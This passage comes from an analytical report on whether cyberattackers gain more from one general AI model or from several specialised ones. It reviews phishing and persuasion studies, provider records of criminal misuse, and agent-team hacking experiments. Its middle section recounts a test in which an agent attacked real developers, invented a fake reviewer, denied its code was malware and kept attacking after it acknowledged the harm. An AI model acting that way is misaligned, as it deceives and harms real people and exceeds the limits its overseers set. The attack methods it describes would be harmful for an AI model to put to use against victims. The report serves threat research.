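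Each group had about 25 people, so one person accounts for about four percentage points, and the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one click. The true rate for any of the three better emails could plausibly be 20 points higher or lower. The trial shows that AI emails can work far better than crude spam, but it was too small to establish that they work as well as an expert's.

The experts and the AI system also did different tasks. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration that would interest most students and academics, while the AI system wrote a separate email for each person, based on details such as their recent projects and colleagues. The experts might have done better if they had researched each target individually, but that would have taken human time, which Carlini and colleagues argue AI can save.

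Heiding and colleagues point out that someone with access to a model's weights could further train it for phishing, but they did not try this, so their trial doesn't show whether a specialised model would get more clicks. Both of the models they tested are also more than two years old. These general models from 2024 already got about one click for every two emails, and a specialised model would have to beat that rate. However, the recipients were students who had volunteered for a study and had little reason to be suspicious.

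The link in the trial led to a survey, and the researchers recorded only whether people clicked it. In a real attack, the victim would usually also have to type a password into a convincing fake page, and some people who click wouldn't enter one.

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (February 2026) tested what coding agents would produce when asked to build phishing websites, but not whether the pages would fool anyone. Together the two studies cover the email and the website, but a high click rate for one model's emails and a convincing page from another don't show how often passwords would be stolen.

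A study of voice phishing came closer to measuring what an attacker wants, because it tested whether people would disclose sensitive information. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) built a bot that spoke by telephone with 240 participants in a controlled experiment, and more than half disclosed such information. The rate could be lower in a workplace, since participants in an experiment may be less careful than employees protecting a real account. Unlike an email, though, the bot could respond to people's doubts.

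The bot also combined general and specialised models. Specialised speech models were useful for turning the other person's voice into text and the bot's replies into sound, but a general language model decided what to say and so produced the deception.

### Persuasion

The largest experiment on specialised persuasion is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published that December, according to AISI. Across three studies, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move them towards a chosen position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then compared their final opinions with those of people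 who had not had a persuasive conversation.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with a gain of 1.59 percentage points. Post-training could matter more. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.76 points, compared with 8.62 for one from August 2024, although the two were thought to be the same size. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. OpenAI had not released either version as a persuasion specialist, so ordinary post-training for a general product can have a large effect on persuasion.

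Hackenburg and colleagues also deliberately specialised models in two ways. First, they trained them on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, which made no significant difference. Second, they built a reward model to predict how far each reply would move the other person's opinion. At every turn the main model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

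The reward model raised the opinion shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training compute, getting the same improvement from scale would take nearly 80 times as much compute. This is the strongest result here in favour of specialising, because a model small enough to run on a laptop roughly matched one of the leading general models of the year before.

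But the small model relied on a large general model to choose each of its replies. This reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 further conversations. An attacker who copied the method exactly would still need access to GPT-4o and a great many conversations in which someone had measured the effect of each reply. A reward model built on an open-weight model might also work, but the experiment did not test one.

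The reward model helped the leading general models much less. Averaged over two studies, it added 0.63 points to their effect, compared with 2.32 points for the open-weight models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the leading models' replies were more alike, so the reward model had less to choose from. If that is right, a different method of specialising might still help them. On the present evidence, an attacker who already had a leading general model would gain little by specialising it this way.

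The researchers told models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, and the most effective was to provide many facts and pieces of evidence. Models given that instruction moved opinions by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. This gain was about as large as the one open-weight models got from the reward model, and it needed no training. Models also made more inaccurate claims under the conditions that made them more persuasive, but inaccuracy would not deter a criminal.

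However, these experiments provide little evidence about whether a model could persuade someone to reveal a password. A person who changes their mind about a political issue after nine minutes of argument gives up nothing and breaks no rule. An employee who reveals a password usually does so because they believe the request is genuine or feel rushed. Packing a conversation with facts might make an attacker more convincing, or it might make the employee suspicious.

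Personal information could also matter more in phishing than in political persuasion. Giving the models details about the participant made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on politics. In Heiding and colleagues' phishing trial, the emails that suited their recipients got more than four times as many clicks as the adapted spam. However, the experts' single email did as well as the individually researched ones, so most of the benefit may have come from making the message plausible for a group.

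Anthropic also tested whether Opus 5, without its safeguards, could run an online influence operation by itself. The model fell well short, although it could complete AISI's simulated network attack most of the time. An influence operation involves planning and managing accounts as well as persuading people, so this result is only indirect evidence of how well the model could persuade one employee in one conversation. The voice-phishing experiment is the closest of these studies to that situation, but it did not compare its general model with a specialised persuader.

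## Do real attackers use one model or several?

The experiments above measure what a model could do for an attacker, not which models attackers choose or whether they hand a whole attack over to one. Most of the evidence on that comes from AI companies, which ban customers who misuse their models and publish some of what they find. Some attackers use one general model for both hacking and deception. Others use several, but the extra ones are usually general models too, and clear cases of an attacker combining specialised models are hard to find.

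### Breadth among banned users

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done with Claude and matched it to techniques, such as writing malware or phishing, in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard database of attackers' methods. The study covers only some of the accounts Anthropic banned that year, because the team chose those with enough detail about the users' activities to identify the techniques.

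The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago such a range might have pointed to a well-resourced and experienced operation. The number of techniques differed little by skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

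The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. They added the points instead of multiplying them, as risk formulas often do, because multiplying makes the whole score zero if any factor is zero. Someone who had built working malware with Claude but had no known victim would then have scored zero, and Anthropic wanted to catch such people early. The score therefore reflects how much concern a case deserves rather than how much damage the user did.

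The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score. The correlation was 0.27, which means that differences in breadth explain only about 7% of the variation in risk. The state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques and scored the maximum of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of that rise, but a wider range of techniques can't, because the median number stayed at 16.

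The stage at which people used the model was more informative. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Targeted phishing, by contrast, was about as common among the lowest-risk users as among the highest.

These results somewhat support the argument that a model's breadth lowers the barrier to misuse. People with little skill attempt nearly as many kinds of work as experts do, as we would expect if the model supplies knowledge they lack. But the study has no comparison group from before these models existed, and asking Claude for help with a technique doesn't show that the person carried it out successfully.

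The results also count against the argument. If breadth were what made attackers dangerous, users with a wide range of techniques should have looked much more dangerous than the rest. Instead, breadth has become common and no longer separates serious attackers from casual ones. But all 832 users had a general model, so the study compares people who used more or less of its range, not general models with narrow ones. Access to a general model could still matter a great deal to misuse, even though it can't predict which of these users were most dangerous, because they all had it.

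The median of sixteen techniques also doesn't show how many people used Claude both to deceive someone and to break into a system, which is the kind of breadth at issue here. Most of the techniques in the database are technical, so a model that specialised in hacking could have served many of these users. The most common request was for help writing malware, which 560 accounts asked for, and nearly 65% of users wanted help disguising files or code. Phishing became slightly less common over the year.

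How Anthropic chose and counted accounts could distort the figure in either direction. Accounts with enough detail to study were probably more active than most, which would make the typical user look broader. But an attacker who divided the work among several accounts would look like several narrower users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Korean-language ChatGPT accounts that each kept to one kind of job, such as configuring a private network or converting a browser extension. Between them, the operators worked on malware, password theft and phishing emails.

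### Hacking and deception with one company's models

Individual cases are more direct evidence of whether people combine the two skills. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and copied their files.

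Claude then analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. Each note gave exact figures from the victim's accounts and the victim's number of employees, and included threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry.

The threats drew on files from the break-in, so using one agent saved the criminal from having to choose the relevant files and pass them to a separate writing model for each of the 17 victims. But the case is weak evidence about deceiving an employee. People who receive a ransom note already know that someone has attacked them, and the attacker doesn't have to win over a recipient who replies with suspicion.

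The same report covers a fraud in which deception and technical work are harder to separate. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, earning money for the government's weapons programmes. Anthropic found that they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without AI. The fraud requires both skills, because someone who interviews well but can't code will soon lose the job. A model that could only code or only converse would have given these operatives only one of them.

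The most complete example of one company's models supporting an attack chain is the work of a Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in drone technology. Its automated workflows researched and registered web addresses for phishing, sent the emails and monitored which recipients fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until those products no longer detected it. AI also helped to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In the phishing operation, the human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

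Anthropic says that the phishing workflows were based on Claude Code and that Claude modified malware that had been detected. It attributes many other steps only to "AI", so a different model may have done some of them.

The members of this group were professionals with their own malware for Windows, Android and iPhones. Anthropic's findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. In the cost model above, professionals who carry out many attacks gain little from having every skill in one model. The group may have relied on Claude anyway because it was among the strongest models available for each job, in which case its breadth wasn't the reason for the choice. Automating everything around one coding agent may also have been easier.

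An Iranian user similarly used Claude to build surveillance tools aimed at people in Iran. These included spyware, fake login windows and web pages to deliver the malware, some of them disguised as tools for getting around censorship. Anthropic found that the user built and tested the tools with Claude but did not use it to run live operations, so a human still had to carry out the deception.

Breadth can also help criminals with work other than hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts for a fake dating agency, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's models played a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then used ChatGPT to write messages that pressed victims for larger and larger payments. The network also used ChatGPT to help update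 its website, analyse its accounts and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A model specialised in phishing would not have been much use for the bookkeeping. But OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason the scam reached people, so the quality of the AI's writing may not have mattered most.

"One model" is a slight simplification in all of these cases. Anthropic reports that the attackers in its September cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which differ in size and price. Strictly, the evidence is about attackers using one provider rather than one model, but the practical difference is small because an attacker with one account can usually use all of that provider's models.

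Many attacks also involve little persuasion. Anthropic describes several criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They sometimes tricked employees by phone or email, but most of their break-ins began with passwords or access keys that had already leaked or that they found in apps and public code. The French-speaking hacktivist mentioned earlier got into several websites through a previously undocumented software flaw. A good specialised hacking model might have helped attackers like these almost as much as a general one.

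### Why attackers add other models

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding attackers who seemed to use more than one AI model. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to help develop malware. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. The group also asked ChatGPT about using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to automate more of the work, apparently by finding targets online and writing an email to suit each one. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the group did this, or which model it used.

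The group already had one model that could do both jobs, so it wasn't looking for a skill that model lacked. It may have wanted a model that was cheaper or less closely supervised. OpenAI found that ChatGPT sped up the group's existing work but gave it no new offensive capability.

Refusals give attackers another reason to switch models. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the operation had apparently gone ahead without its model. The user's other reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of open-weight Chinese models, running on the operators' own computers. These reports don't prove that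 another model planned the campaign, because the wider effort also had hundreds of human staff.

A case outside cybercrime gives clearer evidence of deliberate switching. Anthropic found a platform for life-science researchers whose developers used more permissive models for the biology requests that Claude would refuse. They tested the system to make sure those requests never reached Claude. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers intended harm, but an attacker could set up the same kind of system.

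Attackers sometimes use a second model because the first can't do part of the job. Someone in rural Bangladesh used Claude to produce fake political news in Bengali, in batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image descriptions. Claude can't generate images, so the operator probably gave the descriptions to another company's model. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video models. Even a very broad model lacks some abilities, which a specialised image or video model can supply.

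The clearest example of attackers dividing work between models is a network of more than 20 fraudulent dating apps run by a studio in China. The operators used Claude to build the apps and to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. A smaller model from another company rated the attractiveness of faces and suggested replies for paid human workers to send, while an image-editing model produced profile pictures. The workers also handled live video calls, which helped convince users that the service was genuine.

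This resembles the arrangement in which a general model works alongside specialised ones, except that the general model did both main tasks, building the software and deceiving people, while the other models did narrower work. If specialised models had been much better or cheaper at long, manipulative conversations, an operator sending more than two million messages a fortnight would have had a strong reason to use one.

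Attackers may also use whichever models they can steal access to. One Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI company's testing system, stole its API keys for several providers (the codes that give software paid access to a model), and switched to using those keys for their own attacks. In such a case, the attacker's choice of model depends partly on what the victim was paying for, so it is weak evidence of which model the attacker would have preferred.

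#### Two cases from outside investigators

Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a novice breached 14 companies using these two AI agents, which did most of the work. Codex is OpenAI's current coding agent, not the 2021 model of the same name. Both agents are general enough to attempt most of an attack, so using two does not mean that either lacked a skill the other had. The case is better evidence that a person can direct an attack with vague instructions. The novice also made serious mistakes, which suggests that the agents did not supply all of an expert's judgement.

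Case reports from security companies, and news stories based on them, are weaker evidence than a provider's own records. A provider can read what a user asked its model to do, while outside investigators usually have to infer it from the traces an attack leaves. Security companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to publicise the most alarming ones, though providers have commercial interests too.

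In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on a system called exploit_agent, which it found on a server the attackers had left exposed to the internet. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system linked several agents running on leading commercial models and locally hosted ones. When a software maker released a security fix, the agents compared the old and new code, inferred what flaw the fix had removed, wrote an exploit and ran it against websites that might not have installed the fix yet. Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

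The operators might have wanted the commercial models for difficult code and the local ones for work that a provider might refuse or notice. They might also have wanted a backup in case a provider banned them. Otto doesn't say which model did which job, so the list of connected models doesn't show whether the attack needed more than one.

The headline also claims more than Google did. Google said that attackers had automated finding and exploiting flaws without a human, but an attack chain can involve much more than that. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites, along with stolen data. But exploit_agent did not need to persuade anyone. This case shows that attackers will combine several models even for a mostly technical task, and it provides no evidence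 that they benefit from having hacking and persuasion in the same model.

### Criminal chatbots and crime for hire

If specialised models were better for crime, we might expect criminals to sell them to each other, and the best-known attempt is WormGPT, a chatbot that appeared on criminal forums in 2023. The security company SlashNext reported that it was based on GPT-J, the small general model from the time of the original Codex, and its seller claimed to have trained it further on material about malware. SlashNext tested it by asking for an email pressuring an employee to pay a fake invoice, and found the result persuasive. So even this supposed specialist started as a general model, and it was sold for both hacking and deception.

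Later products were even less specialised. In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined newer chatbots sold under the WormGPT name and found that they ran on two general models, Grok and Mixtral, with added instructions meant to weaken their safeguards. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly found that Xanthorox, a criminal service whose sellers claimed to have their own model, relied on commercial ones. Customers of such services mostly pay for fewer refusals and perhaps for anonymity. The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was a similar but legitimate product.

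Buyers of unofficial AI services also can't be sure what they are getting. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details. An attacker who needs three specialised models from sellers like this runs that risk three times. This added risk would increase the access cost, *A*, in the cost model.

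Attackers can also buy specialised AI tools. Google reported in November 2025 that underground markets offered them for phishing, malware and finding software flaws. A seller can build a specialised tool on a general model by writing the instructions, connecting the software and hiding everything the buyer doesn't need.

Criminals were selling specialised help long before language models could provide it. A phishing kit contains copies of real login pages and software that collects whatever victims type into them. LabHost rented out such pages by subscription. According to Europol, it charged $249 a month on average and had about 10,000 users. Police from 19 countries helped to disrupt it in April 2024. Other criminals, known as access brokers, break into companies and sell that access. Ransomware developers let others use their malware for a share of the proceeds.

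The attacker who wants the customer records could therefore have rented a phishing page to get the password, or skipped that stage by buying access from a broker. An attacker with some money and contacts could already buy such services instead of finding a partner to write the exploit or the email. For that attacker, the baseline should include these services, which makes the estimated marginal risk smaller.

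But a general model offers things that these services don't. A kit can display a fake login page, but it can't reply when an employee asks why the request is urgent. A broker's customer still has to work out what to do once inside the network, and a general model can help with that. Beginners may also struggle to find trustworthy sellers, while anyone can open an account with a major AI company, though the company may later ban them.

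General models can also increase the supply of specialised services. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it as a service, and another who ran a bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. The buyers got a narrow product and might never have used a general model, so a count of only direct misuse would miss them. In both cases, though, the model's coding or writing ability may have mattered more than its breadth.

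### What the published cases leave out

Each provider sees only the part of an operation that runs on its own models. If an attacker seeking customer records used ChatGPT for the emails and Claude for the exploit, OpenAI might record a phishing case and Anthropic a malware case, and both would appear to involve one model. Published cases therefore probably understate how often attackers use several models. OpenAI connected an influence operation it had disrupted to a later operation that used Claude only because Anthropic had published a detailed account, which suggests that companies might detect more by sharing their findings.

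Models that attackers run themselves are even harder to count. According to Gizmodo, Google found a China-linked group running an open model inside its victims' cloud systems. This used the victims' computing power and left less of a trail than using a commercial model would. An attacker could run a specialised exploit or persuasion model the same way, and no provider would have a record of it. The shortage of known cases involving specialised models is therefore only weak evidence that attackers don't use them.

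Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. An agent that breaks into a company and writes the ransom note is far more likely to be included than someone who asked a chatbot to correct one phishing email. This would make attacks in which one model does everything look more common than they are. In October 2025, OpenAI found that the attackers it banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. Attackers have become more ambitious since then, but many may still use a general model for one narrow task.

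Even a complete record of someone's conversations with a model may not show why they chose it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to criticise American AI. Chinese models were available to them, and OpenAI could not determine why they chose ChatGPT instead. It is also unclear why the criminal who extorted 17 organisations chose Claude Code. It may have been because it could do many kinds of task, because it was good at coding or because it was already installed.

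Evidence from the attackers' side would help with some of these problems. The exploit_agent server is unusual because investigators found the attackers' own setup, which used several models from different sources. Computers seized from other operations could show whether using several models is common.

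## Does a single agent do better than a team of specialised agents?

Attackers choose their tools for many reasons, so even a complete record of their choices would not show which arrangement works best. Controlled tests can provide better evidence. The clearest case so far of one agent combining code with deception also came from a test, although nobody had designed the test for that purpose or asked the agent to attack real people.

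### From a hacking exercise to a fake reviewer

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on two simulated computer networks, where agents had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these tests took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that such actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 tests.

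In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched the internet for keywords related to its task and found an unrelated open-source project. It mistook the project's developers for part of the exercise and attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. It submitted malicious code disguised as a bug fix, invented a second user to vouch for the code, and emailed the maintainers under false identities.

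Another user warned publicly that the code was malware. An extract from AISI's technical report, published by Willison (2026), shows that the agent denied this and planned to have its invented reviewer back it up a few minutes later, so that the support would look independent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

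AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone. This supports part of the argument from breadth, because an attacker who gave a general agent a purely technical goal might also get social engineering they hadn't thought of. The agent also used one record for both jobs, so it could change the code and the cover story together when someone objected.

The conditions were unusual, however. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the providers' misuse filters. Errors in some task prompts made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted limits, and no instruction ruled out social engineering. The faulty prompts only partly explain the agents' behaviour, since some agents exceeded those limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

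AISI cautions that it saw few events and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The deception was less common than the total of 19 actions suggests, because most of them came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved setting up attack tools on the internet, not deceiving people. The Record reports that the agents in two other incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed shortly before, broke into real systems but did not deceive people either.

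The case is also not misuse, because no human was trying to do harm. A criminal would have chosen the target and might have noticed that the agent was attacking the wrong people. An attacker who wanted customer records would have ended up with no records and a public malware warning after a day and a half of work. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, nevertheless says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately equip capable agents to cause harm.

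#### Was it only one model?

AISI later tested whether other models would behave in the same way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises with no connection to the real internet. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

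All eight are general models, so breadth alone can't explain why some attacked and others didn't. The low rates for newer Anthropic models may not carry over to real use, because those models often identified the situation as a possible test of their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its output described the results from its tools as fabricated. A criminal would instruct the model to attack, which AISI never did, so these rates provide little evidence of how well each model would serve a criminal.

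The investigation does suggest one possible advantage of a team. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident in simulation and added facts to the agent's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, about four additions were usually enough for it to say that an attack was out of scope and would harm real people. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions.

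A second agent that only checked the target might therefore have caught the mistake, even if it ran on the same model. But if it had been given the original notes, it might well have made the same mistake.

Agents can also form teams that nobody planned. In one AISI run, an agent left its account details where other agents working on the same challenge could find them, and later agents used them. OpenAI's agents cooperated for much longer before and during their break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They turned an internal software store into a message board and used it over several weeks to share exploits, credentials and assignments, according to Scientific American. A general agent working alone can therefore become part of a team during an attack.

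### Expert roles played by one model

Researchers began using teams of agents for hacking partly because single agents tended to get stuck on one approach. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a single GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known software flaws when it had a description of each flaw, but only 7% without one. Once an agent had started looking for one type of flaw, it had difficulty going back to try another, and its record of the work soon became too long for the model to process at once.

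Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, divided the work among several agents. A planning agent explored a website and decided what to look for, and a manager passed the job to one of six other agents. Most of these six specialised in one type of flaw, such as tricking a site's database into running an attacker's commands. The team had to exploit 14 real flaws in web software without being given any description of them. All 14 were published after GPT-4's training data ended.

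The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, twice as many as a single GPT-4 agent. There were only 14 flaws, so that is about six for the team and three for the single agent. The team succeeded in 18% of individual attempts, 4.3 times the single agent's rate. Two conventional scanning tools found none of the flaws.

But every expert in the best team was GPT-4. The experts differed in their instructions, in the five or six documents each received about its type of flaw, and in some cases in an extra tool. Zhu and colleagues removed these features one at a time to see which mattered:

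- Replacing the experts with one generic hacking agent cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of 2.1.
- Keeping the experts but taking away their documents cut it by the same factor.
- Choosing experts at random, without the planner and manager, cut it by a factor of 13.

Much of the expert agents' knowledge came from documents, which an attacker could also give to a single agent. Planning mattered much more. The experiment is good evidence that dividing up the work helped GPT-4, but it can't show what a model trained to exploit flaws would have added.

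The Incalmo experiment, described earlier, has the same limitation. Incalmo and the 2024 team also each beat a single agent that almost always failed, which left plenty of room for improvement. Today's models fail much less often, so they may gain less from being put in a team.

### Which tasks suit a team?

A larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), supports that suspicion. In comparisons between one agent and several, the team often gets different instructions or more computing power, which makes the cause of any difference hard to identify. This study kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same while comparing a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Depending on the team, the agents worked independently, debated with each other, reported to a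 coordinator, or both debated and reported to a coordinator.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks, including some security work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
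| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks and team designs, using a team instead of a single agent lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. They did badly in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object. A team split this into separate jobs, some of them unnecessary, and spent much of its budget on messages between its agents.

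An attack involves both kinds of work. Several agents could search different parts of a company's software for flaws at the same time, but they would have to obtain an employee's password before using it. If the pattern holds for hacking, an attacker might do best with a team for the search and a single agent for the steps that follow. However, none of the six sets of tasks was a complete attack or involved deceiving anyone.

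Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed AISI's simulated network attack in 8 of 10 attempts, far above 45%, so a team of copies of Opus 5 might do little better than a single copy, at least on a similar network. But the threshold is a rough guide at best, because it comes from only six sets of tasks and from models released in 2025 or earlier.

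In the same study, single agents failed to use facts they had already established in between 15.8% and 25.2% of cases, compared with only 8.3% for teams with a coordinator. The coordinator gathered and checked the results, which seems to have more than made up for any information lost when one agent handed work to another. But for the same amount of text processed, a single agent completed about three times as many tasks as a coordinated team. That difference would matter to an attacker who pays for each word the model reads and writes, but might not matter to one using stolen access.

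Like the experts in the 2024 team, the agents in these teams had assigned roles but no specialised training. Most teams used a single model. In a smaller experiment on the web task, Kim and colleagues mixed different models in 13 ways. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger member. The experiment combined stronger and weaker general models. It did not test combining, for example, a hacking model with a persuasion model, and Kim and colleagues leave teams with domain-specific training to future work.

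### Phishing from one account or several

A team might help more with deception than with planning, since people often trust a request more when someone else supports it. The invented reviewer in AISI's test relied on this. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, using a simulation based on the emails of 149 Enron employees. Language models played the staff and were told to watch out for phishing, while attacking agents wrote to them from colleagues' hijacked accounts. An attack succeeded if the recipient chose to click a link or open an attachment.

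The researchers measured how well recipients told phishing from ordinary email, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recipients scored 0.734 against a single attacker using one account. When old emails from two hijacked accounts were pooled but only one account wrote to the target, the score fell slightly, to 0.708. When the second account also sent supporting messages, the score fell to 0.604.

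Adding more accounts did not steadily improve the attack. Recipients scored 0.704 against four cooperating accounts, almost as well as against one. Two automatic detectors did worse against a pair of cooperating accounts than against a single attacker, but another, Glimpse, did slightly better, scoring 0.584 against the pair and 0.513 against the single attacker.

Which account the attacker used mattered more than how many accounts were used. Recipients scored 0.463 against a single attacker writing as their boss's boss, lower than against any of the teams. A second account also gives the attacker more access, and one agent with both passwords could presumably send both messages. The simulation therefore shows that coordinated messages can be more convincing, but not that two agents are needed to write them.

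Miao and colleagues used models instead of real people as the employees, and models may be easier or harder to fool. The attackers differed in their accounts, email histories and positions in the company, but not in their persuasion training.

### A whole attack from one prompt

In July 2026, Cato Networks, the security company that had examined the later WormGPT chatbots, published a test in which it gave GPT-5.5 a single high-level objective on a laboratory network built to resemble a typical company's. *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the agent researched the network, broke in, moved between machines and extracted data. In the fastest test, it gained administrator control in about 40 minutes.

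This is good evidence that one general model can carry out the technical part of an attack chain with very little direction, though the test included no employees for the agent to persuade. The 40-minute result also drew on lessons from six earlier experiments, so a good deal of human work preceded the single prompt. Cato Networks warned that the test network might not represent all companies' networks, and that the agent's ability to adapt was not evidence that it could discover new kinds of attack.

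The company published no result for a team or a specialised model on the same task, so the 40 minutes can't be compared with either. It tried both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but used the general model for its later scenarios because most attackers could get access to it. This was a sensible way to study the current threat, but it doesn't show whether the specialised model would have been faster or more reliable.

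### The missing comparison

None of these experiments sets a general agent against a team of models that developers had trained for different stages of the same attack. Such a test would need a task with both halves of the customer records case, in which the attacker has to deceive a person and then exploit software. It would also need at least three arrangements with the same tools, budget and amount of human help:

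- one general model working as a single agent
- several copies of that model with different roles
- several specialised versions of that model, with the general version coordinating them

Comparing the single agent with the team of copies would show the effect of dividing up the work, which Kim and colleagues measured. Comparing the copies with the specialised versions would show the effect of specialised training. An attacker would care most about the difference between the single agent and the specialised team, which combines the two effects. If the specialised team did better, its advantage could come entirely from better planning, and a team of general copies might do just as well.

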